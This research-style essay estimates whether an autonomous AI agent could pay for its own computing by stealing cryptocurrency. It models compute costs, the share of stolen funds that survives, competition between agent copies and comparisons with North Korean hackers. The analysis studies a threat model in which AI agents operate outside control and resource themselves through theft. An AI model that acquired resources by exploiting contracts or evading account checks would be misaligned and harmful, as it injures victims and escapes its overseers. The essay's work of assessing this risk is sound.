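According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements.

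At $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs about $2,000 for a 30-day month. The best downloadable models are too large for a single H100, so suppose the agent rents eight, a common size for a server, for about $15,800 a month. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists prices from different sellers of about $2 to $12 an hour per H100, so the same server could cost from $11,500 to $69,000 a month.

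Paid access became cheaper, which Phillips attributes to downloadable models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes (unrelated to blockchain tokens). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models.

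An agent that did that much work every day would cost about $2,550 a month with Opus 4.6, $1,380 with GLM-5.2 or $36 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's prices date from the summer of 2026 and have probably fallen since.

The agent also has to search for targets. The GPT-5 search by Xiao and colleagues covered contracts that developers had put on one blockchain over six months, and it cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. At that rate, searching new contracts there would cost about $580 a month.

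The table adds $580 to each monthly bill and divides the total by the survival rate, which probably lies between 0.14 and 0.85.

| How the agent runs | Monthly cost, one agent | Gross takings needed | Monthly cost, 1,000 agents | Gross takings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access to DeepSeek V4-Pro | $615 | $720 to $4,400 | $0.6 million | $0.7 to $4.4 million |
| Paid access to GLM-5.2 | $1,960 | $2,300 to $14,000 | $2.0 million | $2.3 to $14 million |
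| Paid access to Opus 4.6 | $3,130 | $3,700 to $22,400 | $3.1 million | $3.7 to $22 million |
| Eight rented H100s | $16,400 | $19,200 to $117,000 | $16.4 million | $19 to $117 million |

These totals leave out transaction fees and a small server for the agent's own tools, which might add a few tens of dollars a month. That matters only for the cheapest agent. The choice of model matters far more, since the most expensive of the three paid models costs about five times as much per month as the cheapest. The uncertainty about the survival rate matters about as much as the choice of model, because it changes how much the agent would have to steal by a factor of six.

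A single agent would waste most of a server's capacity. For $15,800 a month, it could buy enough GLM-5.2 access for eleven agents. A thousand agents could share servers and keep them busy, so the bottom right figure is probably much too high. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running a downloadable model on rented processors costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million text tokens written, if the processors are never idle.

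### Steady income matters more than a record haul

The next table shows how long various thefts would support an agent that uses GLM-5.2 and spends $1,960 a month.

| Theft | Gross takings | Net proceeds at 14 to 85 cents per dollar | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flaw in the GPT-5 search | $1,847 | $260 to $1,570 | 4 to 24 days |
| Average theft from a personal wallet, 2025 | $4,500 | $630 to $3,800 | 10 days to 2 months |
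| Median DeFi theft | $500,000 | $70,000 to $425,000 | 3 to 18 years |
| Bybit | $1.46 billion | $204 million to $1.24 billion | 8,700 to 53,000 years |

At this rate, one agent could never spend even $10 million on its own computing, so stealing $1 billion instead would make no practical difference. The famous heists matter only for very large numbers of agents. Even at the lowest survival rate, the money stolen from Bybit would run a thousand of these agents for more than eight years.

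A thousand agents would have a harder time paying for themselves through ordinary thefts. Together, they would need to steal $28 million to $168 million a year, or 4 to 24 percent of the roughly $690 million that all code exploiters took in 2025. They would also compete with one another for the same flaws.

Suppose an agent spends $2,000 a month and has a 1 percent chance each month of a theft that leaves it with $400,000. Its average income is $4,000 a month, twice its spending. But if it starts with enough money for three months, there is a 97 percent chance that it runs out before its first success. An agent that reliably earns $2,000 every month makes half as much on average, but it can keep running because its income covers its spending.

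The savings an agent needs depend on how often it succeeds at stealing. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one success before its money runs out, an agent with a 30 percent chance of success each month needs enough to cover seven months of costs, or about $14,000. An agent with a 1 percent chance each month needs enough for 19 years, or about $450,000, and with that much money it would have little reason to steal for its upkeep.

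A human thief can get through a bad year by taking a job or borrowing from friends. An agent whose human owner pays its bills between thefts has the same advantage, but it isn't self-funding. A self-funding agent also needs money from somewhere to cover its first few months.

An agent may have easier ways to make money than theft. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that received a wallet containing a joke token called GOAT and promoted the token until the agent's holding was worth more than $1 million. Sold at full value, the holding would pay for the GLM-5.2 agent for more than 40 years, but selling that much GOAT would probably lower its price.

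### A profit of $218

The GPT-5 search is a useful test of whether theft pays, because its cost includes searching all the contracts in which the agent found nothing. The two flaws were worth $3,694 and the search cost $3,476, so the profit was $218, or 6 percent of the revenue. If the agent had lost more than 6 percent of the revenue before spending it, the search would have made a loss.

The agent would have lost about $340 even with the highest survival rate in the range, 0.85. That estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the $3,694 is what the agent had after selling its tokens for the blockchain's own currency, which has no issuer to freeze it. But a rival could easily have emptied the $2,500 contract first, and then the agent would have taken in about $1,200 and lost around $2,300.

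$218 comes to $36 a month over the six months in which developers released the contracts. The DeepSeek agent's model also costs $36 a month, but the GLM-5.2 agent's costs $1,380.

Models have since become cheaper and better. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. They also expected attackers to save money by ruling out more contracts before running an agent on the rest. The table shows the profit recalculated under several assumptions.

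| Assumption | Cost | Revenue | Profit if nothing is lost | Profit at 0.85 | Profit at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2025 search | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 | −$336 | −$2,959 |
| Cost falls by 70 percent | $1,036 | $3,694 | $2,658 | $2,104 | −$519 |
| Agent finds four flaws instead of two | $3,476 | $7,388 | $3,912 | $2,804 | −$2,442 |
| Both of these changes | $1,036 | $7,388 | $6,352 | $5,244 | −$2 |
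| Cost falls by 98 percent, still two flaws | $78 | $3,694 | $3,616 | $3,062 | $439 |

In the rows with four flaws, the extra two are assumed to be worth as much as the first two. The 70 percent saving may be too high, because it comes from successful attacks, while most of the search cost came from contracts that the agent failed to exploit.

With both improvements and a survival rate of 0.85, the agent makes $5,244 from six months of new contracts, or $874 a month. This is still less than the GLM-5.2 agent's monthly cost of $1,380. To pay for itself, that agent would have to search other blockchains as well, or find flaws in contracts that hold more money.

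The 98 percent saving comes from AISI's comparison of two models on tasks that both could solve every time. Each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-5 was probably cheaper to run than Opus 4.5, so switching from GPT-5 would save less. But with a 98 percent saving, the search would make $439 even at the lowest survival rate, or $73 a month. That is about twice what the DeepSeek agent pays for its model.

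So the answer depends heavily on whether a very cheap model can find the same flaws, and AISI's evidence on this is mixed. On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which did best on the newer benchmark problems in Xiao and colleagues' tests. On the simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. Searching a single contract for flaws is probably more like the short tasks.

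All these calculations rely on a sample of only two flaws. If searches of this size find two flaws on average and the number varies at random, about one search in seven will find none, and the agent will lose the whole cost of the search.

### Can an agent buy computing with stolen coins?

North Korea steals cryptocurrency largely to pay for imports, and it has to sell the coins to brokers to buy most of them. An agent needs computing, and some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency directly. If an agent could buy everything it needed this way, it would avoid the brokers' fees, the largest potential loss in the survival rate. It would then keep 44 to 94 cents of each stolen dollar, up from 14 to 85 cents. The GLM-5.2 agent would need to steal about $2,100 to $4,500 a month instead of $2,300 to $14,000.

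It also helps that the agent needs so little. A purchase of $2,000 in computing wouldn't affect the price of any major cryptocurrency.

Marino and Juels argue that an AI system that can acquire cryptocurrency can in effect acquire resources, because coins are easy to swap for goods and services. They suggest this is why METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checks whether a model can set up a bitcoin wallet. An agent with a wallet still has to find a seller who will take its coins and keep serving it, which is harder than opening the wallet.

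Many sellers, exchanges and custodial wallet companies check their customers' identities. Custodial wallet companies hold their customers' keys and can also block payments. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal now let AI agents shop for consumers, but the consumer must already have an account. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze an agent's tokens.

A suspended account could hurt an agent more than it hurts a state. If an exchange closes an account that North Korean hackers use, they lose some money and open another. An agent that loses its account with a computing company may lose the server it is running on. The company doesn't need to prove theft to close the account, and might do so because of an unpaid bill, a victim's complaint or unanswered questions.

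The agent may also have trouble finding processors to rent. According to SemiAnalysis, short-term capacity was sold out for every type of AI processor in early 2026, and customers who had it were unwilling to give it up. In such a market, sellers are unlikely to prioritize a new customer with a budget of a few thousand dollars.

### The models an agent could run on

An agent outside a laboratory would probably run on a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A company that sells access to its model can monitor how customers use it and ban those who use it to steal. AISI points out that developers can do neither once anyone can download the weights, and that users can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

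Downloadable models are less capable than the best closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model at hacking and scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In summer 2026, AISI used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to estimate the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

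GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. If the lag runs from that date, the model is about as good at hacking as the best closed models of January or February. Those models came before Mythos Preview, which solved all 12 problems in the May update of SCONE-bench. AISI cautions that its results don't show whether downloadable models will make a similar jump. But GLM-5.3 is probably already better at hacking than GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the models that searched the 2,849 contracts in October 2025.

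Finding flaws with GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in computing. GPT-5's search cost $1,738 for each vulnerable contract it found. An agent would have to steal about $1,200 to $7,100 to recover $1,000, but an attacker earns nothing from a browser flaw until it finds a victim with money to steal.

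## Where does the comparison between human thieves and AI agents break down?

Most differences between human thieves and AI agents lower the estimate of what a single agent could earn. The main exception is searching, since an agent can examine a smart contract for about a dollar, while a person might need hours or days.

### Theft records leave out the failures

A hacker who spends a year reading contracts and finds nothing leaves no trace on a blockchain, and neither does one who sends deceptive emails that nobody answers. In the formula for net proceeds, theft records therefore help to estimate V (the value within reach when an attack succeeds) but hardly help to estimate p (the chance of success).

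Suppose that 1,000 people each spend a year and $5,000 trying to steal cryptocurrency, with these invented results:

| Result | People | Taken by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | $0 | $0 |
| Small theft | 40 | $10,000 | $0.4 million |
| Medium theft | 9 | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Large theft | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Everyone | 1,000 | $12,200 on average | $12.2 million |

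Of the 1,000 people, 950 stole nothing and lost the $5,000 they each spent. A database that records only the 50 thefts gives an average of $244,000, which is 20 times the average for all 1,000 people. If it also leaves out thefts below $100,000, only ten remain, and they average $1.18 million, or 97 times the average for everyone. Without the one large theft, the other 999 people would have taken about $2,200 each on average, less than they spent.

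Real success rates are hard to find. South Korea's military counted about 15,000 North Korean hacking attempts and no major breach in the first nine months of 2024, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). But these were attacks on South Korean targets, many in the defence sector, not attempts to steal cryptocurrency. The count is also fewer than two attempts for each of the 8,400 hackers, so it probably covers only part of their work or treats a whole campaign as one attempt.

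The CryptoCore group's fake recruiters are a closer example. Their three known thefts in 2024 averaged $8.4 million each. If they committed no others, they stole at most $21,000 per person they contacted.

Failed attempts by AI agents are better documented than those by human thieves, because researchers can log every attempt. In the search of 2,849 contracts, GPT-5's average successful exploit brought in $1,847, but its average attempt brought in $1.30 and cost $1.22. Xiao and colleagues say they can't calculate a profit for their main benchmark, which leaves out contracts without a known flaw, much as theft records leave out failed attempts.

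Leaving failed attempts out of the records most distorts forecasts that multiply the average theft by a number of attempts. It doesn't affect yearly totals, since a failed attempt adds nothing to the money stolen. But dividing a yearly total by the number of known thieves overstates the income per thief, because that number leaves out everyone who tried and got nothing.

### What North Korea takes per hacker

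North Korea's hackers work for an organisation that finds targets, places people inside companies and sells stolen coins. The most capable units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency, according to the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). In 2016 or 2017, after other units had successfully robbed banks, the bureau set up a team to steal cryptocurrency. The bureau recruits talented graduates from Moranbong University.

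TraderTraitor, a small part of this workforce, carried out 14 of the thefts the MSMT lists for January 2024 to September 2025 and took $2.58 billion, 91 percent of the total.

North Korea also places workers in ordinary companies under false identities. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, describes thousands of men in China, Russia and elsewhere who get remote software jobs by posing as Americans. The MSMT counts 1,000 to 1,500 in China and says they are the overwhelming majority of those abroad, so "thousands" may be too high unless it includes workers inside North Korea. Their salaries bring in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year.

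Some of these false employees also steal. The MSMT attributes nine of the 31 thefts it lists for 2024 to them. Those nine averaged $2.5 million, while the other 22 averaged $53 million. The false employees may contribute more to theft than these averages suggest, because some share information with the hackers. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises the MSMT for not explaining whether this cooperation is systematic or improvised, so readers can't tell from the MSMT's report how many of the large thefts depended on an insider.

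After a theft, North Korea relies on brokers, mainly in China. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money. MSMT member governments gave China the names and, in several cases, the bank details of people they suspected of helping, but China did not indicate that it had taken any action.

The hackers face little risk of arrest at home. Gerut reports that US courts have sent at least nine Americans to prison since 2025 for helping the false employees, but two North Koreans charged in one of these cases remain at large.

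North Korea stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. CrowdStrike and Chainalysis both give this figure, though they may have relied on the same data. The US State Department put the total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The table divides $2.02 billion by three estimates of the number of North Korean hackers. The estimate of 8,400 comes from South Korea's military. The other two are older and appear in IBTimes UK's *North Korea hackers could 'paralyse' US Pacific Command control centre*. The lower of these came from South Korea's defence ministry and the higher from unnamed experts, according to the article.

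| Estimated number of hackers | 2025 takings per person | Without Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | $297,000 | $82,000 |
| 8,400 | $240,000 | $67,000 |
| 30,000 | $67,000 | $19,000 |

The middle estimate is the most recent, but it dates from October 2024, and the MSMT believes that North Korea's cyber workforce has grown since. These figures are also gross takings. If thieves keep 14 to 85 cents of each stolen dollar, $240,000 becomes $34,000 to $204,000.

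The headcounts include many people who spy on governments or steal military secrets, so takings per thief must be higher. But they may leave out people who pose as employees, and they surely leave out foreign brokers, and the thefts depend on both. A single theft can change the takings per thief more than these counting errors do. Divided among 8,400 hackers, the $7.4 billion that TRM attributes to North Korea in the first ten months of 2026 comes to about $880,000 each, most of it from Binance.

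An agent that runs on GLM-5.2 would have to steal $28,000 to $168,000 a year to pay for itself, or 12 to 70 percent of the $240,000 yield per person. But that yield is an average across an organisation, and it tends to overstate what an independent agent could earn. TraderTraitor depends on a few very large thefts, so one more hacker would not necessarily increase its takings. An agent working alone would also lack the insiders, the brokers and the years of preparation.

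The comparison is closer if the agent works for North Korea. The MSMT found that TraderTraitor and CryptoCore had obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that North Korean hackers use AI models to write deceptive messages and malicious code. Gerut reports that hackers posing as recruiters used AI to generate fake people and video calls. An agent inside such an organisation could use its brokers, but people would then control the money, so the agent would not be self-funding.

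Andariel, another North Korean group, is a better precedent for a self-funding agent. It mainly spies, but it also locks victims' files and demands ransom to cover its own running costs, including rented computing. Its members work for the state, which presumably supports them even if a ransom attempt fails.

### More copies leave less for each

Many copies of an AI agent can run at once, so agents can examine far more contracts than a person can. A thousand copies could check all 2,849 contracts in about three hours if each contract took an hour, which is the time limit in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark. This raises n, the number of targets tried, and lets agents go after sums too small for any skilled person to bother with.

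But copies of an agent find many of the same flaws. Even Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which come from different companies, found the same two in this search. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 and Sonnet 4.5's cost more, so two thieves who each paid for one search would together have spent at least $6,952 to take $3,694.

Suppose new flaws worth $100,000 appear each month, after all losses, and each agent has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. If several agents find the same flaw, each is equally likely to get the money first. In the third column below, the agents' chances are independent. In the last column, they all find the same half of the flaws.

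| Agents | Total taken, independent searches | Average per agent | Average per agent if all find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $75,000 | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $99,900 | $9,990 | $5,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

If each agent costs $2,000 a month to run, this pool of flaws could support about 50 independent agents or 25 that all find the same flaws. Real copies would fall between these two cases. If starting an agent is easy, people will probably keep adding them until the average one barely covers its costs.

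Someone who owned all the copies could give each one different contracts to avoid paying for the same search twice. The copies would also find flaws sooner than a single agent could, but they would still be dividing the same pool of money.

The first search of old contracts also has an advantage over later ones, because it may find flaws that have been there for years. Once agents have exploited those flaws, they can steal only from new contracts or from old ones that better models can break.

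Code exploits can't take more than DeFi services hold. On 30 October 2026, users had $83.95 billion worth of tokens deposited in these services, a measure called total value locked (TVL), according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

Counts of this money vary widely. EconoTimes' *DeFi Liquidity Ratios Rise as TVL and Stablecoin Supply Decline* (2026) gave a total of about $122 billion on 17 October, while EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Drops 1.8% as Weekly Changes Split Across Major Protocols* (2026) gave $87.8 billion on 26 October. A real fall of more than a quarter in nine days seems unlikely, so the two counts probably used different methods. One possible reason is double counting. A user who deposits ether in one service may receive a token in return and deposit that token in another, and some counts include both deposits.

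Lido, which locks up customers' ether to earn interest, and the lending services Aave and Morpho held $51.6 billion of the $87.8 billion. An agent that can't find a flaw in any of these three could steal at most the remaining $36.2 billion, which is spread over all the other services.

Even that is far more than thieves could realistically take. Code exploiters took roughly $690 million in 2025, less than 1 percent of what DeFi held in October 2026. If thefts became much more common, users would probably withdraw their money, and the prices of the stolen tokens would fall. The 2025 total is a more practical guide. If agents had taken all of it and human thieves nothing, it could have supported between about 4,000 and 25,000 agents at $1,960 a month each, depending on the survival rate.

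This limit doesn't apply to agents that can steal keys. The money taken from Binance and Bybit was in the exchanges' own wallets, outside DeFi.

### Owners can run the same search

The developer of a smart contract can have an agent attack a copy of it before putting the contract on the blockchain. Xiao and colleagues built this option into their test software. The developer has an advantage because a thief usually can't examine the contract until it is public, and by then the developer may have fixed the flaws the agent found.

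A contract is harder to defend once it is running. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts in their search, but they got no reply from one and found no way to contact the other. A better model would not have helped, because both flaws had already been found and they could reach nobody able to fix them.

Defenders also sometimes get the best models first. For example, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available within six to twelve months, which would end the defenders' head start between November 2026 and May 2027. The head start is of little use to developers who have abandoned their contracts.

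If AI had already helped attackers much more than defenders, code exploits should have brought in more money in 2026 than in 2025. The available figures don't show a clear rise:

| Period | Average taken per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $57 million | Mostly code exploits, from *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* |
| 1 January to 27 March 2026 | about $35 million | The same |
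| January to June 2026 | about $60 million | DeFi losses without KelpDAO and Drift, including some stolen keys, from Gattermayer and colleagues |
| November 2026 | $21.5 million | Incidents that CertiK classed as exploits |

The sources define their categories differently, and the half-year figure leaves out the borderline Liquid Network theft. Losses are also too uneven to draw conclusions from a month or two. Less money in DeFi also means less to steal, whatever tools attackers and defenders have.

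The number of thefts rose to a record in the first half of 2026, by TRM's count, but losses did not clearly rise. This could be because AI helped attackers steal from small contracts while the owners of large ones used AI to protect themselves. It could also be due to better counting of small thefts, or to more contracts with little money in them.

In tests, AI has clearly made attackers more capable. Cheng and colleagues write that the best models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits for ordinary software, even with most protections switched off, whereas Mythos Preview can build complete attacks on widely used programs. But the tests don't measure how many flaws owners found and fixed with the same models, and theft records don't include the thefts those fixes prevented. The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't show that attackers have gained more than defenders.

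Companies also froze a much larger share of the Binance money in 2026 than of the Bybit money in 2025. This lowers the estimated earnings of an agent that steals billions in stablecoins, but not of one that steals $20,000 and exchanges it within a minute.

### Are human totals a floor or a ceiling?

The argument for treating the human total as a floor on what agents could steal is that agents can already repeat much of what human code exploiters do, at a lower price. Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million from their newer problems a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm these abilities could cause. Mythos Preview has since matched the human thieves on every problem in a newer set. Copies of an agent can also search around the clock. If agents can find every flaw that people find and some that people miss, their takings should eventually exceed the human total.

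This argument works only if the agents reach the money first. Once someone else has emptied a contract, an agent that could have carried out the same theft earns nothing from it. Agents and people together might steal more than people do now, while the agents' share stayed well below the current human total.

A lower bound on what AI agents could earn is even harder to defend if it's based on all cryptocurrency theft. Thieves took most of the money stolen in 2025 and 2026 by compromising keys, and solving every smart contract problem in a benchmark doesn't show that an agent could have stolen from Binance.

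Human thefts may be a ceiling on what AI agents could steal. North Korea's thousands of skilled hackers took a record of about $2 billion in 2025. They have had almost a decade of practice, a state that protects them and brokers who buy their coins. An independent agent has none of these. It also has to compete with other agents for a limited number of flaws, and owners can use the same models to fix those flaws first. It therefore seems unlikely that agents without such support would take more than the hackers did.

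But records of human theft also reflect how much time thieves had and which targets they thought were worth attacking. The agents found two flaws among the 2,849 contracts, and no thief had used either, perhaps because a skilled person could earn more elsewhere. Running an agent costs $1.22 per contract, which is low enough to search contracts that may not be worth a person's time.

Thefts from small targets alone probably wouldn't raise agents' earnings above the ceiling. A hundred searches as productive as that one would bring in less than $400,000, under 0.1 percent of what code exploiters took in 2025. A single flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money could bring in much more. An agent that drained the $491 million in Tornado Cash before anyone else did would take most of a normal year's code exploit total in one theft, though it would still have to find buyers for the coins.
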